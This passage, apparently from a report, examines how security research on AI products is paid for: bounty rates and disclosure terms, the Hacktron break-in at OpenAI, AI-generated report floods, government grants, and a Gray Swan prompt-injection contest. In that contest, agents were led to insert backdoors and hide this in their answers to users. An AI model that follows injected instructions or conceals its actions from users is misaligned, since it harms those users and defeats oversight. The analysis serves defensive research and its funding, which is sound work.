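| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, other harmful agent actions, leaks | $7,500 | Public | No term in the launch announcement |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
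| Google, AI products | Harmful actions, data leaks, model theft | $20,000 | Public | After reasonable notice |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Applicants and invitees | Non-disclosure agreement |

Microsoft revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in Piao and colleagues' sample, mostly to adjust its prices and the criteria that determine them. It publishes a separate severity scale for AI flaws with a description of each type. For example, a manipulated input counts when it reliably produces a highly unexpected output. A researcher can use the scale to estimate a flaw's rating before working on it for weeks. Most vendors with AI rules offer only a list of product names or types of attack.

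### Hacktron's entry into OpenAI

A break-in at OpenAI on July 25, 2026, shows how these rules worked for a very serious finding. Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had been looking for flaws at leading AI companies for several months. Three of its researchers, signing as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), published their account, *Hacking OpenAI*, on September 13, and some later reports wrongly date the break-in to September.

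The team combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a mistake in the company's own sign-in system. This gave them control of several employees' ChatGPT accounts, through which they could reach OpenAI's internal code. They proved it by submitting a harmless proposed change to the company's main code repository, and say they avoided reading anything sensitive. Employees can also connect ChatGPT to email and to the messaging service Slack, so a real attacker might have reached much more. Anyone who logged in to the forum, employee or not, could have lost control of their account.

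Hacktron reported the first part that morning through OpenAI's bounty program, added proof of access in the afternoon and then stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse, which makes the forum software, had its own fix ready two days later.

OpenAI paid $6,500 on September 1. It commented on the scope of the award in Hacktron's timeline without disputing the amount, and *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the same figure. The amount is also the top of the ordinary range in OpenAI's 2024 rules. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) also covered the break-in.

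The payment looks low for access to a leading AI company's internal code. Kanchwala reports that the team spent just under $3,000 on AI models, which leaves about $3,500 for three people's work. At the $75 an hour assumed earlier, that would cover 47 hours, or about two days each. The team went from its first discovery to OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours, but only after months of preparation.

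Under the November rates, a critical flaw in a core product could have earned up to $30,000 before bonuses, nearly five times as much. An exceptional one could have earned $100,000, or $172,000 with every bonus. OpenAI agreed to make up the difference on awards from the 30 days before the announcement, but Hacktron's payment came about a month too early to qualify.

Old rates can't fully explain the size of the award, because the $100,000 maximum had been in place since March 2025. The bounty's scope is a better explanation. OpenAI said that the bounty explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and that the award recognized only the flaw on its own side. OpenAI can't easily invite people to attack another company's servers, and Discourse has its own bounty. But attackers ignore such boundaries, and this attack needed both flaws. A bounty that prices each flaw separately will undervalue a finding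 that is dangerous because it combines them.

Hacktron also took a legal risk. OpenAI's 2024 rules required researchers to use only their own accounts, stay within scope and stop immediately if they found confidential data. Entering employees' accounts went beyond what those rules allowed. But vendors often reject reports that don't demonstrate impact, and the proposed code change demonstrated it clearly. OpenAI chose to pay, but a researcher who counts on it doing so again could end up without safe harbor.

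### When a bounty also buys silence

Hacktron published its findings after being paid, but left out a link at OpenAI's request. Hacktron sells security services, so the resulting news coverage was probably worth more to it than the $6,500 bounty. The freedom to publish can therefore matter to researchers as much as the size of the bounty.

Google's position is the most generous in the table. Brown and Jaycox write, "We buy bugs, not silence." To receive a reward, researchers must give Google reasonable notice and time to fix the flaw, but Google doesn't try to control which flaws they disclose or how. Some researchers send it drafts to check.

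OpenAI requires more of researchers in its security bounty. When the program opened in 2023, TechTarget reported that it forbade researchers to disclose the flaws they submitted. Under the 2024 rules, researchers had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorized release, which the company aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Because this was a target rather than a deadline, a researcher whose flaw remained unfixed after 90 days would still need permission. In its November 2025 policy on cataloging flaws, OpenAI (2025) asks researchers not to share details while it works on a fix, and promises to agree on a disclosure date with them afterwards.

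The company does allow publication in practice. In the summer of 2026, for example, it allowed a report on Bugcrowd, *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), about ChatGPT apparently leaking one user's personal and health information to another. The report earned $2,000 despite having the platform's highest priority rating. Uzonyi complains of a failure in triage and discusses how hard it is to tell a real leak from data the model has invented. Other researchers can learn from this only because the report is public.

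Researchers' public reports are especially important for flaws in services that run on the vendor's own computers. The software industry gives publicly known flaws a number, called a CVE ID, so that people can look them up. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE IDs to flaws on its servers, and it never assigns them to jailbreaks or configuration mistakes. Hacktron describes the sign-in flaw as a configuration mistake, so the flaw would not get a CVE ID under that policy. If Hacktron had not published the flaw, customers might never have learned about it.

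OpenAI and Anthropic require a non-disclosure agreement for their jailbreak bounties, so they pay for silence as well as a report. Keeping the method secret is easy to justify when a jailbreak yields weapon instructions. But an agreement can also prevent participants from saying that the safeguards failed at all, how often they failed, or how long the vendor took to respond. Buyers and regulators would benefit from this information, and attackers would learn little from it. A vendor could let participants publish it and keep only the method confidential.

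## How bounty prices and report floods change who takes part

OpenAI presumably raised its bounties in November 2026 to attract more or better reports. Whether that works depends on how strongly researchers respond to money and whether the company can keep up with the reports. Economists have studied both questions, mostly in programs for ordinary software.

### A race between researchers and attackers

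In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) model a bounty as the prize in a race. The vendor first chooses a release date and announces a bounty *p* for a severe flaw. Then *n* expert researchers and *m* attackers decide how hard to search, and whoever finds the flaw first wins. A winning researcher collects the bounty and a gain in reputation worth *r*, and the vendor fixes the flaw. A winning attacker gains *W*, for example from a ransom, and the vendor loses *B*.

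Let *K* be the probability that the released product contains a severe flaw, and *P* a person's chance of finding it first. The expected payoffs are

Researcher: K × P × (p + r) − ½ × c × e²

Attacker: K × P × W − ½ × c × e²

where *e* is the person's own effort and *c* sets how expensive effort is. Searching twice as hard costs four times as much. *P* rises with a person's own effort and falls when their rivals search harder. Leaving aside minor flaws and the release date, the vendor wants to minimize

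K × [B × (chance that an attacker wins) + p × (chance that a researcher wins)]

The model has two main results. A higher bounty makes researchers search harder, which improves their chances and reduces the attackers'. And whenever it makes sense for the vendor to offer a bounty and both sides have some chance of winning, the program increases the vendor's expected profit. If effort costs both sides the same, the researchers' combined chance of winning is

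n/(n + m) × [1 + mK(p + r − W) / (c(n + m)(n + m − 1))]

and the best bounty is

p = ½ × (B + W − r) − c(n + m)(n + m − 1) / (2mK)

A vendor should pay higher bounties when a breach would cost it more or attackers have more to gain, and lower ones when researchers value the credit for reporting flaws.

Suppose five researchers and five attackers search a product that has a 50% chance of containing a severe flaw. Searching at full effort (*e* = 1) costs each of them $1,000, so *c* is $2,000. An attacker would gain $30,000, the credit is worth $10,000 to a researcher, and a breach would cost the vendor $100,000. Without a bounty, the researchers would find an existing flaw first 36% of the time, and the vendor's expected loss would be about $31,900. The best bounty, $24,000, raises the researchers' chance to 53% and lowers the vendor's expected cost, including the bounty, to about $29,900.

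The vendor saves only $2,000 because it now pays $24,000 for findings that researchers would often have reported for the credit alone. If running the program cost more than $2,000, the vendor would do better without it. Gal-Or and colleagues also count a benefit that this example omits. Participants agree not to publish before the vendor is ready, so the vendor avoids the cost of surprise publication.

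The model fits some AI flaws badly. *B* covers only the vendor's own losses, and in the example the best bounty falls to zero once *B* drops to $52,000, however much other people lose. So a vendor that loses little when a jailbreak harms a stranger would offer nothing for it. Like Park and Park's model, this one also assumes that the vendor can fix a flaw once someone finds it, so it doesn't suit prompt injections that have no complete fix.

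Users may also benefit less than the vendor does. In 2024, Gal-Or and colleagues concluded that vendors with bounties would release software earlier and with more flaws, since researchers would find some of them later. In the version they published in 2026, they are more cautious, presenting early release as a result of the basic model that may disappear if the vendor is slow to check reports and ship fixes.

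In the model, private programs do best when they invite only a few researchers. Each additional researcher reduces the others' chance of winning, so they all search less hard. With ten attackers, the best number to invite is about five.

Zhou and Hui (2026), in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, consider not only researchers and attackers but also people who will report a flaw if the bounty is high enough and misuse it otherwise. Because a bounty gives these people a reason not to attack, it can be worthwhile even for a vendor whose own staff or AI tools are good at finding flaws. But it may also make committed attackers search harder, and a vendor can't outbid every other buyer. According to Pesoli and colleagues, the exploit broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone flaws in 2024, although such prices are for exclusive attacks that work reliably.

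### How researchers respond to higher bounties

The usual measure of how reports respond to bounties is the price elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the amount supplied divided by the percentage change in price. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated it to be 0.1 to 0.2 at the median, using more than 3,800 monthly records of HackerOne programs between August 2014 and January 2020. At that elasticity, a 10% higher bounty would bring only 1% to 2% more valid reports.

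The median program received four valid reports a month, and the median bounty was about $367. If such a program doubled its bounty and the elasticity was 0.2, it would receive about 4.6 reports a month. Its monthly spending would rise from about $1,470 to $3,370, or roughly $3,200 for each additional report.

Sridhar and Ng conclude that researchers mostly want experience, reputation or the satisfaction of helping. They acknowledge that the true elasticity is probably higher than they estimated, because they had no reliable data on how severe the flaws were. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if companies with small budgets believe bounties will work for them. HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers care least about price and the best researchers care most.

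*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) supports that distinction. It examines what happened after Google raised its bounties in July 2024. The maximum for flaws in the most sensitive products rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rates for the least sensitive products stayed the same. Across all flaws, the elasticity was about 0.2, similar to that at HackerOne.

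In the most sensitive products, by contrast, researchers reported about six flaws during the 18 months before the raise and about 20 in the six months after it. The average payment for these flaws rose from about $7,400 to $16,600, which gives an elasticity of 7.24. If the raise caused the whole increase in reports, Google paid roughly $17,600 for each additional flaw, only slightly more than the new average payment. In the HackerOne example, each additional report costs more than four times the new bounty.

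The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on so few flaws, with a plausible range of 2.2 to 32.4. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products that October. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in the most valuable findings remained. Two other Google programs, whose rates hadn't changed, saw no significant increase.

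The bounty increase attracted a small group of unusually productive newcomers, but did not noticeably raise the total number of newcomers. It also led experienced participants to spend more time on valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report flaws they come across while doing something else, and hardly respond to price. A minority hunt for flaws as a major source of income, and can move to whichever program pays best.

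A vendor that wants more serious findings should raise its top awards first. No vendor in Piao and colleagues' survey had used its top award to draw specialists to AI flaws. OpenAI's larger awards for critical flaws may draw some specialists. Its larger awards for medium flaws will probably bring few additional reports, though they will pay researchers closer to what the work costs. When the number of reports changes little with the size of the award, it means that many researchers will work at a loss, not that they earn enough.

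Bounties can also discourage people who aren't eligible for them. In November 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and HackerOne began paying outsiders to find security flaws in the programming language Python. Python's maintainers didn't claim the rewards because of the conflict of interest. *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) compares them with the maintainers of Java, another language, using data up to 2019.

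After the bounty began, Python's maintainers reported fewer bugs and also proposed fewer improvements, which the bounty didn't cover. The decline is partly good news, because bugs had become harder to find. But the maintainers may also have learned less about their own software because they searched it less. This risk matters more for open-source AI tools that volunteers maintain, since an AI company can tell its employees to keep looking for bugs.

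### Report floods and entry rules

A bounty attracts bad reports as well as good ones, and someone has to read them all. Sridhar and Ng noted that public programs receive about ten times as many invalid reports as private ones. They wrote this before language models made it easy to produce a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist.

Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) recount in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* that AI-written reports were having severe effects by early 2026. Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. The curl project ended its bounty in January after a flood of AI-generated reports. Its maintainer had said months earlier that even lowering the reward would put off some highly skilled researchers, so closing the program was probably a hard choice.

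Other organizations kept paying but made it harder to take part.

| Program or platform | Entry rule |
|---|---|
| GitHub | A working demonstration of every reported flaw, and stricter limits on scope |
| Immunefi | One report a day for newcomers until their first paid report |
| Cantina | A deposit on each report, which spammers lose and honest researchers get back |
| Code4rena | Tighter submission limits for people with a poor track record |
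| Sherlock | No payout below a minimum number and share of valid reports |
| Bugcrowd | Permanent bans for sending masses of low-effort reports |
| Node.js, on HackerOne | No reports from newcomers without a track record |

Sherlock's rule dates from 2023, before the flood. GitHub's took effect in May 2026.

Such rules can also stop good reports. The security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, and reviewers closed the reports without payment because the firm hadn't shown that an attacker could exploit the keys. Showing that would have required a real attack. Hacktron took that kind of risk at OpenAI without repercussions, but a vendor can't reasonably expect every researcher to do so.

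While some bounty programs are disappearing, Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, which Pesoli and colleagues describe as a record and an increase of over 40% on the year before. Zhou and Hui put the number of recipients at more than 700, so the average was about $24,000 each. A company with paid reviewers can handle a volume of reports that would overwhelm a small open-source project.

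These programs mostly cover ordinary software. AI vendors face the same flood of reports, some of which take longer to check because the attack works only some of the time. Requiring a working demonstration could therefore exclude a genuine attack that failed during the test.

### When entry rules help the vendor

Entry rules make it harder for researchers to take part, but they hardly affect attackers, who can exploit a flaw without reporting it. Oyama and colleagues add this difference to a version of the race model in which a person's chances depend on their effort relative to their rivals'.

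Researchers join only if their expected payoff from searching covers the participation cost, *f*. Each new participant reduces the payoff for the others, so people keep joining until the payoff equals *f*. When a platform raises *f*, some researchers leave, and the odds improve for those who remain until taking part is worthwhile again. The vendor's cost is now

K × [B × (chance that an attacker wins) + p × (chance that a researcher wins)] + β × (researchers' total effort)

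where *β* is the triage burden, the cost of handling the reports that one unit of search effort produces.

The base case has ten attackers, a bounty of 20.46 and a breach cost of 30, in arbitrary units. Raising *f* from 0.1285 to 0.175 shrinks the pool from 25.81 to 8.79 experts (the model allows fractions of a person). Those who stay search harder, but the group's total effort falls from about 9.25 to 3.68. Attackers' chance of finding an existing flaw first rises from roughly 58% to 81%. Expected damage therefore rises by about 3.6, while the vendor saves only about 2.4 in bounties.

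| Triage burden *β* | Vendor's cost before the rules | Vendor's cost after the rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 13.100 | 14.277 | +1.177 |
| 0.20 | 14.950 | 15.013 | +0.062 |
| 0.40 | 16.801 | 15.748 | −1.053 |
| 0.60 | 18.651 | 16.483 | −2.168 |
| 0.80 | 20.502 | 17.218 | −3.283 |

With no triage burden, the rules leave the vendor 1.177 worse off. Total effort falls by 5.57, so the vendor saves 5.57 × *β* on triage. The vendor therefore gains from the rules only when *β* exceeds 1.177 / 5.57, or about 0.211.

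When a vendor has more to lose from a breach, the rules become worthwhile only at a heavier triage burden. If a breach costs 100 instead of 30, the threshold rises to 0.849. At that level the rules drive out every researcher, so the vendor is choosing between a program with very high triage costs and no program.

A platform might not notice the damage because, in the base case, each remaining researcher's chance of winning rises from 1.69% to 2.30%. Success rates and average earnings therefore improve while the vendor becomes less secure.

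The threshold applies when the vendor leaves its bounty unchanged after the rules change. In the base case, a vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the rules, because it could get fewer reports just by lowering the bounty. The numbers are also illustrative. Oyama and colleagues found a threshold in all 14 sets of values they tried, but it ranged from 0.118 to 1.916, and vendors can't read *β* directly from their accounts.

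The model's most important omission is worthless reports. It assumes that reports increase with honest search effort and that each costs the same to process. Platforms introduced the rules to stop worthless reports, so the model leaves out the rules' main benefit and probably makes them look worse than they are. It may also exaggerate the harm by assuming that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. The low rediscovery rates in older software give reason to doubt that assumption.

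Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that doesn't require knowing *β*. A rule has certainly helped if the vendor's savings on triage and bounties exceed the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a vendor saves $200,000 a year and a breach would cost it $50,000. If it receives three fewer valid severe reports, the added damage is at most $150,000, so the rule has helped. If it receives ten fewer, the added damage could be anything up to $500,000, so the test is inconclusive.

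The assumption that attackers escape the rules holds especially well for prompt injection, because an attacker can plant instructions in an email or a web page without an account with the vendor. Jailbreaking a hosted chatbot usually requires an account, so identity checks on the product itself could inconvenience both attackers and researchers.

Zhou and Hui also doubt that a vendor should always aim for fewer bad reports. Penalties for duplicate or invalid reports take time away from searching because people spend it checking their findings. That can leave a vendor worse off if it relies heavily on outsiders and already handles bad reports cheaply. Technology that makes reports cheaper to process usually helps, if it isn't too expensive.

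### What an accepted fix costs

Pesoli and colleagues, who argue that flaws are now easier to find than to fix, distinguish a candidate report, which is only a suspicion that a flaw exists, from a confirmed flaw and from a fix that the software's maintainers accept. Let *N* be the number of candidates and *s* the share that turn out to be genuine. Then

Cost per confirmed flaw = (G + V) / (N × s)

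Cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

*G* is the cost of generating the candidates and *V* is the cost of checking them. *R* covers preparing fixes and tests, and *T* covers the maintainers' work reviewing and releasing them. Proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw, where necessary, costs extra.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws, reading 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and writing 20,000 for each. At the prices Pesoli and colleagues list for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each candidate costs $1.50. A person earning $75 an hour then spends an hour checking each one and finds that 5% are genuine. Each genuine flaw takes eight more hours to fix and test, and another four to review and release.

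| Result | Cost each |
|---|---|
| Candidate report | $1.50 |
| Confirmed flaw | $1,530 |
| Accepted fix | $2,430 |

An accepted fix would still cost $2,400 if the model cost nothing to run, but about $1,280 if 20% of the candidates were genuine instead of 5%. A more accurate model is therefore worth far more to the people fixing the software than a cheaper one.

People who submit reports without checking them pass most of the cost to the vendor, since each report costs the sender $1.50 and the vendor $75. With a $367 bounty and a 5% chance of being right, each report brings in an average of about $18 in bounties, so senders make the most money by submitting as many as possible.

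A $20 deposit would change that, because the sender would lose it 95% of the time. A careful researcher who is right 80% of the time would lose an average of $4 in deposits per report, or less if the platform refunded honest mistakes, as Cantina does. But the deposit has to grow with the bounty. It would have to be more than $1,050 to discourage the same sender from chasing a $20,000 award, and many unpaid researchers couldn't afford to risk that much.

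## Money from governments, charities, security firms and competitions

Besides vendors, governments, charities, security firms and competition organizers also fund research on the security of AI products. Each has its own reasons for funding it, which affect what researchers study and how much of their work the public can read.

### The British proposal for jailbreak reports

In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) backed the idea of programs in which outsiders report jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* sets out the proposal, which adapts how companies already handle ordinary software flaws. The proposal covers both bug bounties and disclosure programs, according to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*.

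Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes the agencies' advice that a vendor should define what counts as a success, deal with the weaknesses its own staff can find before opening the program, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The agencies warned that triage could take a lot of work and that a program doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left open what incentives participants need, how to judge severity and how public the programs should be, and the answers will largely determine what a program costs and who will join it.

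In February 2026, the British government asked for information on securing AI infrastructure. HackerOne (2026) replied by recommending legal protection for researchers and three services that it sells: disclosure programs, bug bounties and testing by outside experts.

Vendors have been slow to follow the advice. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training program MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the nonprofit FAR.AI, reviewed the reporting channels that August. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). In October 2025 Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

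Anthropic has since opened a program similar to the unpaid kind in the British proposal. It covers jailbreaks that make its model Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the program because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. If they are right, the threat of lost sales was more effective than advice, and taxpayers didn't have to fund a bounty.

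### What governments pay for

AISI employs its own team to attack AI models. Its leader, Xander Davies, told The Star (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026) that the team shares its results with the models' developers, which try to fix the problems and report back. The team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

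Outside researchers rarely get that kind of access, but AISI needs the vendors' cooperation to keep it, which may make the institute reluctant to embarrass them. It does publish general results, such as its finding, reported by Computer Weekly, that every system it had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. That is a useful warning, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between products.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also funds outside researchers. In March 2025 the UK government announced a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI security, including misuse. AISI's *Grants* page lists attempts to bypass safeguards among the problems the fund covers. Grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could pay for 25 to 100 projects. Even the smallest grant would pay for more than a dozen findings like the one in the Devin ledger.

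However, Rehberger couldn't have applied on his own, because the fund is for universities and nonprofits. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on agreed milestones. An independent researcher, unlike a university, often can't cover salaries during the wait. Milestones also suit a planned study better than a search for flaws, since nobody can promise to find one by a set date. Applicants must propose research that wouldn't happen without the grant, which is a sensible way to avoid replacing private money, though AISI can't easily check it. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's list of contracts, gives August 1, 2025 as the closing date.

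The NCSC also runs the Vulnerability Research Initiative, through which it works with outside experts on technologies it cares about. The Stack points out that the initiative offers no reward for disclosing a flaw. Kev Breen of the security firm Immersive warned in ITPro's *Industry welcomes the NCSC's new Vulnerability Research Initiative* that this might put researchers off. The NCSC has said little about who takes part. It is also part of a signals intelligence agency, and such agencies sometimes have their own uses for unfixed flaws.

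Other public money reaches AI products less directly. The EU's European Innovation Council partly funded *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of prompt injection against AI tools for hacking. In the summer of 2026, the British research agency ARIA offered £2 million to £3 million for a single team of attackers, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. That is at least ten times the largest Challenge Fund grant. But the program aims to show that AI can help prove critical systems secure, so the attackers probably won't spend much time on chatbots or coding agents.

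### A private broker or a public body

Governments could also pay people directly for finding flaws. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compared a public body such as CERT/CC, which relied on free reports and warned everyone about a flaw, with a private broker such as iDefense, which paid for reports and warned only its subscribers.

In the model, one researcher and one attacker look for the same flaw. The broker decides how much to pay the researcher and what to charge users. Many users would lose little in an attack, and a few would lose a great deal. The broker earns the most by charging a price that only the third of users with the most to lose will pay.

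In the model, such a broker gains by leaking a flaw after warning its subscribers. Without the leak, a subscription would protect users only from flaws that the attacker would later have found anyway. Leaking lets attackers use every flaw the researcher reports, which makes a subscription worth more but leaves the two-thirds of users who don't subscribe exposed.

Like a higher bounty, though, the broker's payments make the researcher search harder and leave the attacker less likely to be first. It follows from Kannan and Telang's equations that users are better off with a leaking broker than with an unpaid public body only if

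fall in attacker's chance of being first > 20/27 × researcher's chance of being first

The fraction is the sum of two costs, each divided by what all users would lose in an attack. Losses among people who don't subscribe contribute 8/27, and subscription fees contribute 12/27.

The table applies the equations to the values Kannan and Telang use in their graphs, assuming that nobody finds a flaw without trying. Losses are in arbitrary units. Users' losses include subscription fees. Total losses include payments to the researcher but not the subscription fees, which are income for the broker.

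| Arrangement | Attacker finds the flaw first | Users' losses | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body that pays nothing | 42% | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Broker that leaks | 22% | 19.0 | 15.7 |
| Broker that doesn't leak | 37% | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| Public body that pays | 25% | 8.4 | 10.8 |

The leaking broker pays researchers the most and leaves the attacker the smallest chance of being first, yet users do worst under it. They would be better off with no market, which is equivalent to having the unpaid public body in this example because it receives no reports. Users do slightly better under a broker that keeps flaws secret. But if researchers report enough flaws without payment, users do worse even under that broker than under the public body, because subscribers pay for warnings they would otherwise have received for free.

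The paying public body succeeds in the model partly because it is assumed to set its prices to minimize total losses. A real agency might also want to protect its access to vendors or keep some flaws for spying. The model also leaves out vendors, so a warning helps only if users can protect themselves. Kannan and Telang assume a single broker that faces no penalty for leaking, but a broker known for leaking might lose its customers and suppliers. They left testing the model against real data to later researchers.

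Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar scheme for jailbreaks, in which an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, alert every affected vendor and reward the finders, although vendors would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long vendors take to fix them. The FLARE-AI reporting tool already sends reports to CERT/CC.

### Who finds the flaws

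Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, collected the credits for about 177,000 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026 in all kinds of software. Individuals without a stated employer found 52.6% of them, and other outside organizations, including security firms and universities, found 16.5%. Vendors' own teams found at least 4%. The finders of the remaining 27% are unknown. Some individuals may have had employers that the credits didn't mention, so the organizations' share could be higher.

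Only part of the evidence concerns AI products. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 529 flaws in open-source software for building and running language models. Of these, 348 (66%) came from the bounty platform huntr and only 39 (7%) from reports by four security firms. The firms' real share is probably higher, because the researchers removed 326 of the 392 reports published by one firm, Protect AI, as duplicates of flaws they had from other sources. About four-fifths of the 529 were ordinary software flaws.

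Jailbreaks and other prompt-based attacks often appear in informal online communities. *PrompTrend* (2025) gathered 198 distinct examples there, 43% from the chat service Discord and 31% from Reddit. It searched only these communities, so it shows that hobbyists share such attacks but does not measure what proportion of all attacks they find.

Lbath and colleagues counted about 2,600 official records since 2018 in which people credited AI systems with finding flaws. That is less than 1% of the more than 300,000 records from that period, though people don't always mention the tools they used.

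AI is changing which companies' software outside researchers examine. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large companies early access to a model that was unusually good at finding flaws. Mosk found that outside researchers who had previously worked only on those companies' software then reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software, without becoming less active overall. Vendors with less capable tools may therefore receive more outside attention without paying for it, at least for flaws in ordinary code.

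### Research as marketing

Security firms such as Mindgard and Hacktron do much of the public security research on AI products as advertising. These firms don't need the vendor's permission or a bounty, and they have a reason to publish detailed, readable accounts.

A security firm also has a reason to make the danger sound as great as possible, because a reassuring result might persuade customers that they don't need its services. Kannan and Telang noted in 2005 that many people in the industry believed security firms were "scaring" the market to sell their services.

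The findings can still be true. OpenAI confirmed Hacktron's, and Cursor eventually fixed what Mindgard reported. The problem is greater when readers can't check the evidence. To support its warning about prompt injection, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) cites severe flaws that the firm Swept AI found for a client providing "nationwide critical support infrastructure". The paper doesn't name the client or the products, so outsiders can't confirm how serious the flaws were.

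The security firm AISLE handled its conflict of interest better. It sells AI tools for finding flaws, and its staff built *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of such tools, from flaws AISLE had discovered. They tell readers to treat the test as a vendor's benchmark and have released the data and raw results so that others can check their choices.

Academics don't have to sell anything to pay for their research, so they can study a whole category of products, including obscure ones. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes flaws in AI email assistants, which the researchers reported to 67 vendors. All four makers of the underlying software frameworks acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the 63 app makers did. The flaws received 16 CVE IDs. None of these flaws had a fix when the paper came out, so the researchers withheld the IDs to avoid helping attackers find the flaws.

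Academic work is also biased, because journals and conferences reward technical novelty. Piao and colleagues found that researchers, like vendors, focus more on technical flaws than on harmful content.

### A competition on prompt injection

Competitions pay many people to attack several products at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest on prompt injection that the security company Gray Swan ran. AISI and several AI vendors sponsored the contest, and the prizes totaled $40,000.

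Participants tried to make AI agents do something harmful, such as adding a backdoor to a program, in 41 simulated situations. In nearly all of them, the agent's final answer to the user also had to conceal what had happened. The organizers hid the models' names and shuffled their order so that participants wouldn't all choose the same target.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | 464 |
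| Models | 13 |
| Attempts | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 |
| Lowest success rate (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.5% |
| Highest success rate (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 8.5% |

Every model failed at least some of the time. Successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with attempts over the three weeks of testing, with no sign that the flaws were running out. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 situations and against nine models.

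The sponsors got this work cheaply, with prizes averaging about $86 per participant, or $4.63 per successful attack. Assuming each attempt took one minute, participants spent more than 4,500 hours and earned less than $9 an hour on average, so they evidently had reasons besides money to take part. These figures exclude the costs of Gray Swan's staff and of running the models.

The public received the rankings, general descriptions of the methods and the software for running the tests. Gray Swan published only 95 of the successful attacks, all against the open model Qwen, after checking that they didn't work on any closed model. It gave participating vendors the attacks on their own models and on open ones, and gave AISI and CAISI everything. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model against a larger private set. But since most of the attacks are private, outsiders can't check most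 of the results themselves.

Vendors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, helped design the situations in which Gray Swan tested their models. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI got the best results, but those from Amazon and Meta did worse, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism toward the vendors that helped. Publishing a ranking of named products is also more useful to buyers than most bounty programs, which reveal little about how products compare.

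The success rates don't show how often attacks work in practice. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. But they couldn't adapt an attack over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues caution that a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results. The researchers hope to repeat the contest every quarter with new situations and models, which would provide some of the regular testing that volunteers rarely do.

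### Charitable money

Charities have no product to sell and don't need a vendor's goodwill, so they could fund the dull or unwelcome security research that other funders avoid. But some of the largest grants with charitable backing are for alignment research instead. The charities Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures support the Alignment Project, alongside governments and companies, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and awarded its first 60 grants, according to a government announcement reproduced by Granted AI.

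That is more than five times the size of the Challenge Fund. *The Alignment Project*, run by the AI Security Institute, offers up to £1 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, but applications are now closed. Some of this work may eventually make prompt injection harder, but a researcher who wants to test a coding agent for leaks would have trouble qualifying.

The AI Safety Fund comes closer, since its calls for proposals included cybersecurity and the testing of AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each. But the forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the fund isn't as independent of vendors as a charity could be.

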